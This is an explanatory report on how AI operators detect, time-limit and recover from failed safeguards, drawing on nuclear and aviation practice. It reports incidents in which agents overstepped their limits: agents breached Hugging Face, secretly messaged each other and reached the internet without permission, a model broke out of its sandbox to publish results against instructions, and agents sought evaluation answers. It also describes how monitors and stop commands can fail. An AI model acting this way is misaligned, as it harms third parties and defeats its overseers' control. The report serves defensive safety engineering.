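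According to its newer figures, from 18 August 2026, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system surfaces concerning activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. For models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI requires this monitoring during all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and evaluations that involve tools. Since 7 August, it has also required the monitoring whenever its more capable Astra model runs with tools.

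OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, though this varies widely between workloads. An operator with thin margins therefore has a strong incentive to monitor less.

A coverage percentage also depends on what the developer counts. Before these changes, OpenAI focused its monitoring on internal coding agents and its most advanced training runs, and did not monitor every workload that used tools. A developer can therefore cover 99.9% of its coding traffic while agents elsewhere in the company run without the same monitoring.

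### Two incidents from 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws and had switched off the protections it uses in customer products. An internal research model did most of the damage. The case concerns a developer's research systems rather than a public service, but OpenAI's technical report gives unusually precise times for what happened and when staff noticed.

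A month earlier, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending had got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the sequence of events from emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

| | Attack on Hugging Face | Access to the Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 11–13 July: agents compromise production servers | 18 June (19 June in Australia): an agent retrieves public and non-public data |
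| Discovery by OpenAI | 19 July: an alert; 20 July: staff find evidence linking the agents to the attack | By 12 August: staff record the incident after a retrospective review |
| Notice to the victim | 20 July, after Hugging Face had found the intrusion itself | 10 September: an email, which staff read on 11 September |
| Public disclosure | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI | 24 September by the Australian government |

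OpenAI took nine days from the first intrusion to connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Hugging Face was faster to detect the attack, which its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says was first surfaced by AI-assisted anomaly detection. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes.

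OpenAI had several earlier warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent leaving messages for other agents in a shared software store and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the alert to the evaluation, and the on-call staff said the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the software store had crashed, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt the store, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July.

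The rebuilt store blocked three early attempts to reach outside addresses. Less than two days later, agents reached the internet, and they later used a previously unknown flaw in the store. The blocked attempts gave evidence about the routes the agents had tried but very little about routes nobody knew of.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports these warnings, and OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. On 27 June the alarm worked and people looked into it, so more frequent checks would not have helped. They lacked a rule requiring them to stop the run unless they could show it was safe. OpenAI's 30-minute rule now requires this for the most serious alerts.

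The alert of 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. At 14:43, agents began reading 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. If the 30-minute rule had applied to this alert, staff would have been expected to pause the run by about 12:33, roughly two hours before the agents began reading the secrets.

A 30-minute delay in alerting staff can still be too long. On 11 July, agents uploaded a specially made file to Hugging Face at 04:35, obtained confidential settings from one of its servers at 04:38, and had posted working credentials for other agents by 05:04. An alert 30 minutes after the upload would have arrived just after the credentials had spread. OpenAI says its current monitor would have caught the earlier activity and paged staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but it is the company's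 own estimate, and it assumes the people paged would have acted differently from those on call on 27 June.

OpenAI (2026) gave preliminary findings on 21 July. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company first revealed the agents' secret message board in a conference talk on 5 August and published the full technical report on 26 August.

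In the Medicare case, most of the delay came before anyone outside OpenAI could respond. The incident went unrecorded for up to 55 days, until a review of billions of agent runs. OpenAI then took at least another 29 days to send an email, for the total of 84 days reported in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) notes that the Australian government's systems had not detected the breach either. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

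OpenAI's email went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. With a daily check, a message should wait 12 hours on average and never more than 24. This one waited almost 36, so staff either skipped a check or overlooked the message. A minister told reporters that the inbox attracted hoaxes, which would make a genuine warning easier to miss. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email was sent.

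An operator can look for delays like these by testing the whole response process. A planted attempt on the coding agent should trigger an alert that reaches the person on duty and leads to a decision, and staff should record the time of each step. A test that ended when the monitor raised a flag would have passed on 27 June and missed the delay.

### Tests that a system may recognise

A monitor's score on crude planted attempts may overstate how well it catches real ones. Similarly, if an agent behaves better when it recognises a test, the test-based estimate of 1 harmful attempt in 50,000 sessions will be too low.

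OpenAI's report shows that agents can reason about where a test comes from. In May, an agent that couldn't find a file searched Hugging Face because it had inferred that the exercise might have originated there. The agents in the July attack also looked for solutions to their evaluation. They were trying to get the answers rather than to appear well behaved, so this isn't evidence that they hid anything. But an agent that can identify a test is closer to being able to behave differently during one.

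More frequent testing may make tests easier to recognize, since the system sees more examples and a more regular pattern. Agents that leave notes for each other, as OpenAI's did, could in principle pass on what the tests look like. The operator can hide the schedule with only a small increase in detection time. If it runs each day's test at a random time within that day, a failure goes unseen for 14 hours on average, compared with 12 hours when the test runs at the same time every day. Testing at completely random times, once a day on average, would raise the average to 24 hours.

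Realistic test content is harder to produce than an irregular test schedule. OpenAI is adding automated probes to its research systems that regularly test its controls, along with decoys that raise an alarm if an agent touches them. It has also used past incidents as test material. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal use of a model that could work alone for very long periods, after the model had repeatedly got around restrictions. OpenAI built a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it, then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity.

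The first version of that monitor was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since tuned it to interrupt users less often. The monitor should be retested after each such adjustment, because a change that removes false alarms can also remove real ones. Replays are useful for these tests, although the model does not always repeat the same action in the same situation, and replays cover only the kinds of misbehaviour that staff have already noticed.

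## How long a system may run with a safeguard out of action

When a check shows that a safeguard has failed, the operator must decide how long the service may continue without it. Stopping at once may not be the safest choice, because a stop can also do harm.

A nuclear plant that has lost both emergency diesel generators depends on the grid to power most of its safety equipment, and it also helps keep the grid stable. Shutting down immediately could destabilise the grid and cut off the plant's only remaining supply, so running on briefly can carry less risk than stopping. But the reactor could also trip by accident, with the same effect, so the specifications allow only 2 hours to restore a diesel. Even if the repair fails, the delay can make the shutdown safer. According to the NRC, the grid's dispatcher can use the time to raise output at other plants or disconnect selected customers,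 and the plant may be able to wait until demand has fallen.

An abrupt stop can do damage in an AI service too. Carlucci and colleagues describe a stop command that arrives after an operation has removed something but before it has created the replacement. For example, a coding agent moving a customer's records might have deleted the old table but not yet filled the new one. They also describe an agent that stops running while it has exclusive access to a shared resource, which then stays locked. These scenarios are hypothetical, drafted by a language model and checked by the researchers, but programmers know both faults from ordinary software.

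These risks justify much less delay than the risk to the grid does. Suppose every session in the hypothetical coding-agent service, with its assumed figures, lasts an hour. When the monitor fails, the operator could refuse new sessions and let the roughly 420 in progress finish. On average, about 0.004 more harmful actions would get through before the last session ended than if the monitor were working.

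Running any longer without the safeguard needs another reason, usually that customers want the service to continue. An operator may reasonably accept some risk to keep the service running, but should decide how much before a safeguard fails. The NRC warns nuclear plants against treating the time its specifications allow as an "operational convenience" for routinely taking redundant equipment out of service.

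### Fixed repair classes

Airlines use fixed classes. A minimum equipment list names the items that may be broken when an aircraft takes off. Under the FAA's *Development and Use of an Operator's MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023), guidance from the US aviation regulator, an airline needs specific authorisation to use such a list. Each item has a letter that sets the time for repair. A glossary from the aviation vendor Aviatize gives the categories, which it traces to an FAA order:

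| Category | Time for repair |
|---|---|
| A | The period stated for that item |
| B | 3 consecutive calendar days |
| C | 10 consecutive calendar days |
| D | 120 consecutive calendar days |

The periods for categories B, C and D exclude the day of discovery. Category A has its own starting rules, which Bentley (2017) describes in an article for an aviation training firm. A period that the list gives in flights or flying hours begins with the next flight, and one given in flight days begins on the flight day after discovery.

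Mechanics only need to look up a letter, not estimate risk while a plane waits at the gate. Aero Corner's *The MEL* explains that an aircraft with a broken item that isn't on the list stays on the ground, and that an airline cannot gain more time by logging an old fault again as a new one.

An AI operator could copy the airlines' classes, but not the number of days allowed in each or the way airlines count them. If the coding agent's operator didn't count the day of discovery, a monitor that failed just after midnight could stay out of action for almost 24 extra hours, and about 0.19 more harmful actions would get through in that time.

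### Calculated repair times

Nuclear plants also start from fixed times, which the NRC's *Final Revised Model Safety Evaluation* attributes to experience, risk insights and engineering judgement. With the NRC's approval, a plant may extend some of them by calculating a "risk-informed completion time":

allowed time = risk budget / added risk rate

One outage may add at most a 1 in 100,000 (1E-5) probability of damage to the reactor core and a 1 in 1,000,000 (1E-6) probability of a large early release of radioactivity. The plant's risk model gives the added risk rate, which is how much more likely an accident is while the equipment is out of service.

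If a broken pump adds 2E-4 a year to the frequency of core damage, a risk budget of 1E-5 lasts 1E-5 / 2E-4 = 0.05 years, or about 18 days. If the pump adds only 1E-4 a year, the budget lasts 36.5 days, but the NRC caps every calculated time at 30 days. NRC staff call the original fixed time the "front stop" and the cap the "back stop".

Once the plant's operators expect to use more than a tenth of the budget, they must take steps to reduce the risk, such as postponing other hazardous work or speeding up the repair. In the 18-day example, the outage would use a tenth of the budget in less than two days. The operators also may not voluntarily put the plant in a state where the total frequency of core damage exceeds 1E-3 a year. If an outage added that much to the frequency, the budget would last less than four days.

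The risk model must match the plant as built and operated, and the plant may use only calculation methods that the NRC accepts. A plant also can't use a calculated time if it has lost a whole safety function, for example because both redundant pumps have failed. The NRC's training manual describes an earlier version of the rule that allowed calculated times after some unplanned losses of a whole function. The NRC suspended its approval of that version in 2016, citing concerns that arose while it reviewed plants' applications.

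### Applying the formula to the coding agent

When the coding agent's monitor fails, an extra 0.19 harmful actions a day get through. Suppose the operator sets a risk budget of 0.02 harmful actions per outage, which means accepting one extra harmful action for every 50 outages that use the whole budget. The agent may then run without the monitor for 0.02 / 0.19 = 0.105 days, or about 2.5 hours.

The budget is a choice, and the formula can't show whether it is a good one. The safety argument allows at most one harmful action every 50 days, so a budget of 0.02 harmful actions equals one day's harm at that maximum rate.

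A stricter reading of the nuclear rule would not allow the 2.5 hours. The service has only one monitor, so when it fails, nothing is left to stop harmful actions the agent has permission to take. The operator has lost the whole function, and a nuclear plant couldn't use a calculated time after such a loss.

A second monitor would allow a longer outage. Suppose it also stops 95% of attempts and its misses are independent of the first monitor's. Then 0.0005 harmful actions a day get through when both monitors work, and 0.01 when one is broken. The outage adds 0.0095 a day, so the same budget lasts about two days instead of 2.5 hours.

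The two monitors may not fail independently, since they may use similar models or run on the same servers. If a nuclear plant hasn't established by the end of the fixed time how far an unplanned fault extends, the NRC requires it to include the higher chance of a shared fault in the calculation or take extra measures to protect the remaining equipment. For the coding agent, a 10% chance that the second monitor has the same fault would cut the allowed time from two days to about 17 hours. The operator should therefore test the second monitor before relying on the full two days.

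### When the clock starts

The 2.5-hour limit is correct only if the operator notices the failure immediately. With daily tests, a silent failure lasts an average of 12 hours before a test detects it. The expected harm by then is 0.095, almost five times the budget. Starting the clock at discovery leaves out this harm and gives the operator another 2.5 hours.

The operator could instead start the clock at the last successful test, the latest moment when it had evidence that the monitor worked.

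| Monitoring interval | Longest outage if the clock starts at discovery | Expected extra harmful actions in that outage | Repair time left if the clock starts at the last successful test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 7.1 days | 1.35 | None |
| Daily | 26.5 hours | 0.21 | None |
| Hourly | 3.5 hours | 0.03 | 1.5 hours |

If the 2.5-hour limit runs from the last successful test, it keeps the total outage within 2.5 hours only if the operator tests at least every 2.5 hours. With less frequent tests, the time has already run out when anyone finds the fault, and the service must enter its fallback mode immediately. This gives the operator a reason to test more often, because shorter intervals leave more time for repair. If the limit runs from discovery instead, a team that tests once a month gets as much repair time as a team that tests hourly.

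Counting the time limit from the last successful test would be impractical for emergency diesel generators. They are tested monthly, so a 72-hour limit would usually have expired before a test found a fault. Plants can tolerate counting from the discovery of the fault because the generators are on standby, whereas the coding agent's monitor is in use all day.

Counting an outage from the last successful test is pessimistic, since the fault probably began later. If logs show that a software release broke the monitor at 14:10, the operator can count from 14:10. Without such evidence, it should count from the last successful test.

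A time limit can't undo harm done before the outage was discovered, so the required action should include looking for that harm. Carlucci and colleagues propose that, if losses have occurred, a developer audit everything an agent did while oversight was inadequate. The coding-agent operator should audit without waiting for a reported loss, because a customer may not have noticed a deleted backup or a planted security flaw. If the operator tests the monitor daily, it would have up to 10,000 sessions to re-examine, and the repaired monitor could do most of the review from stored records.

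### Agents that act faster than people can respond

A completion time of 2.5 hours is long enough for an engineer to respond. If the person on duty took 30 minutes to restrict the service, about 210 sessions would start in the meantime, and the expected harm would use up a fifth of the budget.

The allowed time shrinks as the rate of attempts rises. If a malicious instruction in a software library raised attempts a hundredfold while the monitor was down, an extra 19 harmful actions a day would get through and the budget would last about 90 seconds. No on-call engineer can read, understand and act on an alert that quickly. In the Hugging Face attack, agents took three minutes to get from a planted file to confidential settings.

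Carlucci and colleagues treat the general problem as a hazard in its own right, in which an agent works faster than its overseers can detect and stop what it does. They would have the developer slow the agent down or hold back its output until oversight catches up. Besides stop commands that come too late because of slow decisions or queued warnings, their analysis includes scenarios in which the command fails even though someone sends it:

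- Automated systems have already picked up the harmful output and passed it on.
- Processes that the agent started keep running after the agent stops.
- The shutdown needs the agent's cooperation, and the agent doesn't respond.
- An engineer withdraws a permission, but a stored credential from before the change still works.

The analysis doesn't show how often any of these happens, but it implies that an operator can't rely on telling the agent to stop. The operator also needs to be able to cancel the agent's credentials, close its network connections and hold its output, all from outside the agent.

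The operator can decide which actions must be automatic by comparing the allowed time with how long its staff take to respond in drills. If staff take longer than the allowed time, software has to act first. For the coding agent, software should restrict access and hold actions that the monitor hasn't approved. People can diagnose the fault, repair the monitor and contact customers, since delaying those tasks does little harm once the agent can no longer act.

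Holding unapproved actions protects against a monitor that crashes, but not against one that keeps running and approves everything. To cover this silent failure, the restriction should take effect directly when the monitor fails the planted tests. Planting three different attempts at a time would keep false alarms rare, which matters because, as Carlucci and colleagues point out, a mistaken stop makes people less willing to issue or obey the next one.

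Automatic action also means that staff do not have to find someone with the authority to restrict the service. The published frameworks do not specify who has this authority, although developers may have assigned it internally.

### When the hazard rate is a guess

The times calculated for the coding agent all depend on the assumption that it attempts serious harm in 1 session out of 50,000. If the true figure is 1 in 5,000, the monitor can be down for only 15 minutes before the outage uses up the budget. If it is 1 in 500,000, the operator has about 25 hours. An operator that doesn't know which figure is right can't be very confident that a limit of 2.5 hours will keep an outage within the budget.

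The NRC considers this less of a problem for reactors. It says most uncertainties have little effect on the risk from longer repair times because they tend to affect the plant similarly with and without the broken equipment. For the coding agent, though, if the attempt rate is twice as high as assumed, twice as much harm gets through both with and without the monitor, so the difference also doubles and the allowed time halves.

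One reply is that fixed limits don't need a hazard rate. The NRC's 30-day cap applies whatever the risk model shows, and an airline mechanic can apply a three-day limit without knowing the chance of a crash. An AI operator could sort its safeguards by what remains when one of them fails. The times here are only illustrations:

| When the safeguard fails | Time for repair |
|---|---|
| Nothing else prevents an irreversible harm | None; software restricts the agent at once |
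| An independent, recently tested safeguard prevents the same harm | 12 hours |
| Only later review or record-keeping suffers | 10 days |

This reply is partly right, because staff can apply a class without estimating anything and the operator can set it cautiously in advance. But the protection it gives still depends on the true rate of attempts. A one-hour limit on running without the monitor would stay within the budget if attempts were up to 2.5 times as frequent as assumed. If they were ten times as frequent, a full hour would use four times the budget. A fixed limit is safe at every possible rate of attempts only if it allows no time for repair.

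Classes also require someone to rank the safeguards by importance. Carlucci and colleagues declined to rank the hazards they found because estimates from public information would give a false impression of precision. They left the ranking to developers with access to their own incident records. An operator with such records can at least avoid some mistakes, such as allowing the same repair time for a blocking monitor as for a reporting tool.

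While its hazard rates remain guesses, an AI operator should treat the fixed time as the maximum and use the formula only to shorten it, whereas a nuclear plant uses its risk model to extend a fixed time. The operator should also put a high estimate of the hazard rate into the formula. For the coding agent, a month of data can't rule out a rate almost twice the assumed one, which would cut the calculated time from 2.5 hours to about 1.3.

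### Repeated and overlapping outages

Limiting how long each outage may last does not limit how many outages occur. Suppose the coding agent's monitor broke every day and staff always repaired it in 2.5 hours. They would never miss a deadline, but the outages would add 7.3 harmful actions a year, as many as the safety argument allows from all causes.

The NRC therefore also requires the added risk of core damage from all use of calculated times to stay below 1E-5 a year. A single outage that used all the risk it was permitted would reach that yearly limit.

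In *Assessing the Impact of TSTF 505 Initiative 4b Risk-Informed Completion Times*, Zoulis of the NRC estimated the cumulative effect of longer outages. Zoulis took risk models of nine plants and increased the time that equipment spends out of service for testing and maintenance.

| Time out of service | Increase in core-damage frequency across the nine plants |
|---|---|
| Twice the normal time | 12% to 49% |
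| Five times the normal time | 49% to 291% |
| 30 days a year for every item | 265% to 1,003% |

The 30-day case is deliberately extreme, and Zoulis expects plants to use the extensions rarely. Some of the highest figures also include combinations of outages that plant rules would forbid. One plant reached 1.08E-4 a year, slightly above the NRC's threshold of 1E-4, although the paper's text describes the results as below it.

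For the coding agent, the operator could allow 0.2 extra harmful actions a year, enough for ten full-length outages. At one failure every 50 days, the operator would need about seven. The operator would also need a rule like the airlines' ban on logging an old fault as a new one. If an engineer restarts a faulty monitor every two hours and it fails again within minutes, the service has had one long outage, and the clock shouldn't reset with each restart.

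If another fault or other change occurs while a nuclear plant is relying on a calculated repair time, the NRC requires the plant to recalculate it. The plant must do this before a planned change, and within 12 hours or the original fixed time, whichever is shorter, after an unplanned one. If the new repair time is shorter than the time already elapsed, the shutdown deadlines start to run. Some combinations of faults allow no repair time, such as the loss of two diesels and a required grid connection.

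Twelve hours would be far too slow for the coding agent. If its traffic doubles one hour into a monitor outage, about 40% of the budget is already gone and the rest runs out twice as fast, leaving 46 minutes instead of an hour and a half. Software can update this figure continuously from the traffic logs, but staff relying on a printed figure would overrun the budget.

The operator also has to watch for alternating faults that overlap. Suppose one monitor fails, a second fails shortly before staff repair the first, and the first fails again before they repair the second. Staff may meet the deadline for each repair, yet the service may run for weeks with at least one monitor always out of action. An additional time limit can prevent this if it runs from the first fault until every safeguard is working again.

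## Fallback to safer modes, and the conditions for restart

If a repair is late, the service has to enter a fallback mode. A nuclear plant steps down from hot standby to cold shutdown. An AI service has more choices, because the operator can separately remove the agent's tools, replace its model or turn away some users. The table lists seven modes, roughly in order of how much customers lose. The entry times are estimates for the hypothetical coding-agent service, whose figures are all assumptions.

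| Mode | What it removes | What it leaves | How fast the operator can enter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operation | Nothing | All tools and permissions, with every safeguard working | Normal state |
| Human approval for consequential actions | The agent's ability to make important changes alone | Reading, drafting and any change a person approves | Seconds, if reviewers are available |
| Read-only tools | Writing files, running commands, sending messages | Reading customers' files, including any secrets in them | Seconds for new actions; minutes to cancel stored credentials |
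| No tools | All access to files and systems | Text, including faulty code that a person may copy | Seconds to minutes |
| Less capable or earlier model | Abilities that only the newer model has | Everything the older model can do with its tools | Seconds if the older model is already running; otherwise hours or more |
| Restricted users | Requests from people outside an approved group | Full capability for the approved group | Minutes if the group exists; weeks if the operator must first verify identities |
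| Full stop | All new work | Damage already done and half-finished tasks | Seconds to refuse new sessions; an hour for current ones to finish |

A mode further down the table isn't always safer, because each mode guards against different faults. Suppose the coding agent's monitor is down and all 0.2 harmful attempts a day get through. Switching to an earlier model doesn't help if that model has the same tools and attempts harm as often. Serving only a tenth of the usual sessions cuts the rate to 0.02 a day, the most the safety argument allows. Restricting the agent to read-only tools prevents it from wiping a database in any session. The operator should choose a fallback for each operating limit in advance, based on what the failed safeguard prevented, and may need to combine two modes.

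Operators can easily switch on human approval, but staffing it is hard. If each session includes five consequential actions and checking one takes a minute, 10,000 sessions a day need about 104 full-time reviewers. Few operators have that many people on call, so customers would have to approve the actions themselves. To keep the rate of harmful actions within the limit the safety argument relies on, reviewers would have to catch 90% of them. But at the assumed rate of one harmful action in 250,000, someone who checked 480 actions a day would see a harmful one about once in two working years, and would probably stop reading closely long before then.

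This mode also needs a rule for when no reviewer responds. In its developer documentation, OpenAI advises customers to pause ambiguous or high-risk changes for human approval and to "fail closed when review is unavailable", which means the action doesn't go ahead.

### Switching while recovery is still possible

Aerospace engineers have a design called runtime assurance for using software that is too complex to verify completely. Its best-known form is the Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. A complex controller flies the aircraft in normal conditions, and a switching program transfers control to a second controller, simple enough for engineers to verify, when the aircraft gets too close to a dangerous state. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has new software as its normal flight controller and a backup based on the control laws of the older 747.

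The program has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still recover the aircraft. Engineers work out the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the aircraft within its limits. The program must switch if the aircraft could leave this set before the next check.

The arithmetic is easier to see with a car. A car at speed v that brakes at a constant rate a needs v²/(2a) to stop. If the program checks for obstacles every t seconds, the car may travel a further vt before it brakes:

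switching distance = vt + v²/(2a)

A car travelling at 60 km/h, with braking at 4 m/s² and a check every half-second, needs about 43 metres to stop, made up of 8 metres between checks and 35 metres of braking. If the program switches to braking only when the obstacle is 30 metres away, the car hits it even though the brakes work perfectly.

In automated driving, engineers call the fallback state a "minimal risk condition", usually a stopped car with its hazard lights on. Some risk remains because another driver can hit a car stopped in a motorway lane. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping, requires the system to ask the driver to take over first. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a manoeuvre to stop, but it must wait at least 10 seconds after the request unless there is a severe fault. At 60 km/h the car covers 167 metres in that time, so the system must keep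 driving competently while it waits.

An AI operator that alerts an engineer and lets the agent continue until the engineer answers relies on the agent in the same way. But the operator could instead hold the agent's actions during the wait, an option that a moving car lacks.

### No verified controller in reserve

A serious weakness of the Simplex analogy is that nobody has a small, verified program that can take over half-written software from a language model and finish it. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) explains why the model is hard to certify as a controller. The model produces plausible continuations of its input, whereas safe operation requires every action to satisfy fixed constraints. Prompt instructions don't enforce those constraints. If a developer adds an external checker, the model only proposes actions, and a separate procedure has to decide which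 ones go ahead.

Falling back to an earlier model provides less assurance than falling back to the 747's control laws, which engineers had analysed and pilots had flown with for years. An earlier model's longer record of use gives some reason to trust it over its successor, but both are the same kind of system and nobody has verified either.

One reply is that a coding agent seldom needs a controller that can continue its work, because most software tasks, unlike a flight, can simply stop. A program that refuses every action may be enough, and engineers can make one small enough to verify. In *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, Ahn (2026) proposes a similar design, in which every consequential action must pass through a gate. If an independent monitor finds a breach, the system enters a restricted state until a person authorises recovery. Ahn places the proposal within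 existing work on Simplex, but reports neither an implementation nor a verified bound on the gate's delay. Without that bound, an operator can't calculate how early the gate must act.

The reply works for most coding sessions, but it fails when stopping leaves something broken. In the earlier example of an agent moving a customer's records to a new table, the operator can recover easily until the agent deletes the old table. The gate should therefore hold the deletion until an ordinary program has confirmed that the new table is complete. If the service falls back before that confirmation, the program discards the new table, and if it falls back afterwards, the program keeps it. Either way, the customer has a complete copy. Engineers can test such a program thoroughly, and it is the closest an AI service comes to Simplex's simple controller.

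### Sending requests to a less capable model

Developers already use fallback models, mostly for individual requests. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes this for GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having High cybersecurity capability. OpenAI used automated classifiers to detect suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at cyberattacks. The checks applied to whole accounts at first, but OpenAI planned to move most of them to single requests. Affected users could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by verifying their identity and joining a programme for trusted users.

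Anthropic has a more detailed scheme for its Claude models. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* sets out where flagged requests go:

| Subject of the flagged request | From Opus 5 | From Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity, such as writing exploits | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Biology with both harmful and beneficial uses | No fallback | Opus 5 |
| Certain work on developing frontier language models | No fallback | Opus 5 |
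| Extracting the model's internal reasoning | Blocked | Blocked |

The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a switch to the older model. The conversation then stays on that model unless the user switches back. If the original request is still in the conversation when the user does so, the classifiers may flag it again.

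When Claude Opus 5.5 is labelled "with fallback", an older model answers some of the requests, so a benchmark score with that label measures the two models together. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a more capable model, has similar routing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that several organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 when it was released because it refused some prompts and Anthropic's system sent others to Opus 4.8. On one test, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%.

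Users need to know when a fallback has happened. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic backed down after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". Anthropic now shows a notice whenever an Opus conversation switches models, and it labels the answer with the model that wrote it.

For customers who connect their own software to the model, automatic switching is off until they configure it. A flagged request returns code 200, the web's standard code for success, with a reason for stopping. A program that checks only for error codes could therefore record an unfinished task as done.

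This kind of routing deals with misuse only while the classifiers are working. If a classifier fails silently, it flags nothing and every request goes to the newer model. To fall back to an older model when a classifier breaks, an operator needs a separate switch that moves all traffic to the older model at once when the classifier misses planted tests.

OpenAI also runs a monitor for unauthorised actions by its Astra model itself. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), when the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or the coding product Codex, the user may have to review the action before the task continues. In customers' own software, the task stops.

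### Withdrawing a whole model

Two cases from 2026 show how developers withdrew a model completely and brought it back. In one, OpenAI paused an internal long-horizon model after it had repeatedly got around restrictions. In one incident, staff told the model to post its results from a public benchmark only in the company's internal Slack, but the benchmark's instructions said to publish them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox and then published the results on GitHub. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

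Before restoring access, OpenAI turned the observed failures into new tests and trained the model to retain instructions over long sessions. It also gave users better tools to inspect what the model was doing and added the session monitor described earlier. It then allowed limited internal use and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

The evidence for restoring access was reasonable but thin. The replay test was small, and OpenAI itself judged the severity of what the safeguards missed. In one missed case, the model issued a command that would have killed every process it was allowed to kill in its computing environment, but the command timed out before it ran. The damage would probably have been limited, but the new safeguards did nothing to prevent it. An operator deciding on a restart should treat the miss as seriously as if the command had run.

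In the other case, the suspension followed a government order. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, together with Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards for selected partners. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's announcement, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Statement on the US government directive*, the order arrived at 5:21pm and the company's other models remained available. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

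The government had ordered a restricted-users mode, but Anthropic hadn't built one and could only provide a full stop. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* offers part of what such a mode needs, because it has users verify their identity before they do high-risk security work. An identity check designed for one purpose, however, may not record the information that a later order requires.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and prompted it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that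 they were extremely strong. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Public access returned the next day, 19 days after the suspension.

Anthropic disputed the need for the suspension. TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'* reports that the company said nobody had shown it evidence of a broad bypass. Every other model the company tested could produce the same attack demonstration. If that is right, the suspension prevented little harm. Customers are still affected, because the new classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

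### Ways a fallback can fail

OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards may mistakenly stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks. The longer a task has run, the more likely it is to have left something in an intermediate state. If the task is restarted on another model, that model may repeat steps the first one completed. For example, if the first agent had sent half of a company's invoices, its replacement might send them again. The operator needs a record of completed steps outside the model, and each step should be safe to repeat.

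Fable 5 had been available for three days when Anthropic suspended it, so few customers can have come to depend on it. A model that a hospital had used for a year would be harder to withdraw, and staff there may be out of practice at working without it. The operator should tell such customers in advance which fallback modes they may get and let them practise using them, so that the harm of stopping the model doesn't become a reason to keep running it with a broken safeguard.

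Falling back to an earlier model requires keeping that model in service. OpenAI's routing depended on GPT-5.2, and Anthropic's depends on Opus 4.8. A developer that retires the earlier model from a product loses that fallback there, even if it still has the weights. The earlier model's servers can also run out of capacity. If 1 in 100 of the coding agent's sessions normally goes to that model, servers sized for 100 sessions a day would receive 10,000 when the whole service fell back.

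A fallback can share the fault that triggered it. If a monitor is broken, an older model behind it is as unmonitored as the new one, and a malicious instruction in a software library may work on both models. In the Fable 5 case, Opus 4.8 answers the requests that Fable 5's classifiers flag, but it was among the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. For those tasks, switching models removes no capability, and only Opus 4.8's own safeguards remain.

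Carlucci and colleagues' definition of lost control includes being unable to reverse an AI system's changes in time. It follows that no deployment should make rollback impossible, and an operator could adopt this as an operating limit. The operator would have to keep the previous configuration complete and ready to run, because old weights are of little use without the matching prompt, tools and safeguards. Both versions would have to be able to read customer data until the operator decided to keep the new one. The agent must also have no access to the backups or the tools for restoring them.

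Even with these measures, rollback restores only the service and can't retract information that has already spread. OpenAI could close its model's public submission, but the other participants would still know the method.

### Who may restart the service, and on what evidence

A nuclear plant operator who finishes a repair within the time allowed can keep operating without asking for permission, but needs the NRC's permission to restart after crossing a safety limit. An AI service could apply the same principle by requiring stronger evidence and a more independent decision to restart after a more serious event. The table illustrates this for the coding agent.

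| Event | Who authorises a return to full operation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
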